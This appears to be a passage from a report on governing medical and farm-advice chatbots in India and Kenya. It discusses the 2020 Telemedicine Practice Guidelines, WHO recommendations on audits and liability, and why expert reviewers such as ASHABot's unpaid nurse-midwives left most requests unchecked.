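Reviewers can infer little about harm from silence alone. In a randomized pilot of MATRI, only 21% of the people assigned to it sent a meaningful message within two weeks, so most of those who were silent had never asked it anything. Follow-up should start from a list of people who received advice, with extra effort for those advised on doses or danger signs.

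### Who has to check, and who is responsible

India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines, and allow them only to assist a registered doctor. The guidelines predate today's chatbots, and the line between general health information and counselling isn't clear. In November 2026, the Pharmacy Council of India warned against prescribing medicines based on AI suggestions and called for strict government action (Farhat, 2026, *Don't Blindly Trust AI for Medicine Prescriptions*), but its warning isn't a law.

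The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that governments have a regulator assess and approve health applications of large AI models, as far as resources permit. It also recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties once such a model is in large-scale use. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the auditors should publish the results, broken down by type of user. For a chatbot that works in several languages, that should include results for each language.

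A WHO list of permitted and prohibited AI uses, posted by Pujari (2026), is stricter. It prohibits medical advice that health professionals have not properly verified. Read literally, this would rule out any service that gives patients medical advice and checks only a sample of it, but the list appears to cover only the WHO's own use of AI.

Liability for harm is less settled. The WHO accepts that AI will inevitably cause some harm and has made recommendations on liability, according to the vaccine alliance Gavi. In a survey of 50 countries in the WHO's European region, half had introduced chatbots for patients, but only 8% had liability standards for harm caused by health AI, according to Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to clarify liability for AI in healthcare*. The survey didn't cover India or Kenya, and none of this guidance deals with farm advice.

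Responsibility also affects whether the checks happen. At Noora Health, the software only advises nurses and doctors, who make the final decision as part of their paid work. ASHABot's nurse-midwives were neither paid for this work nor protected from blame, and they left most requests unanswered. An operator that relies on local experts should pay them for their time, let them say "I don't know" without penalty, and accept responsibility for the answers it sends.
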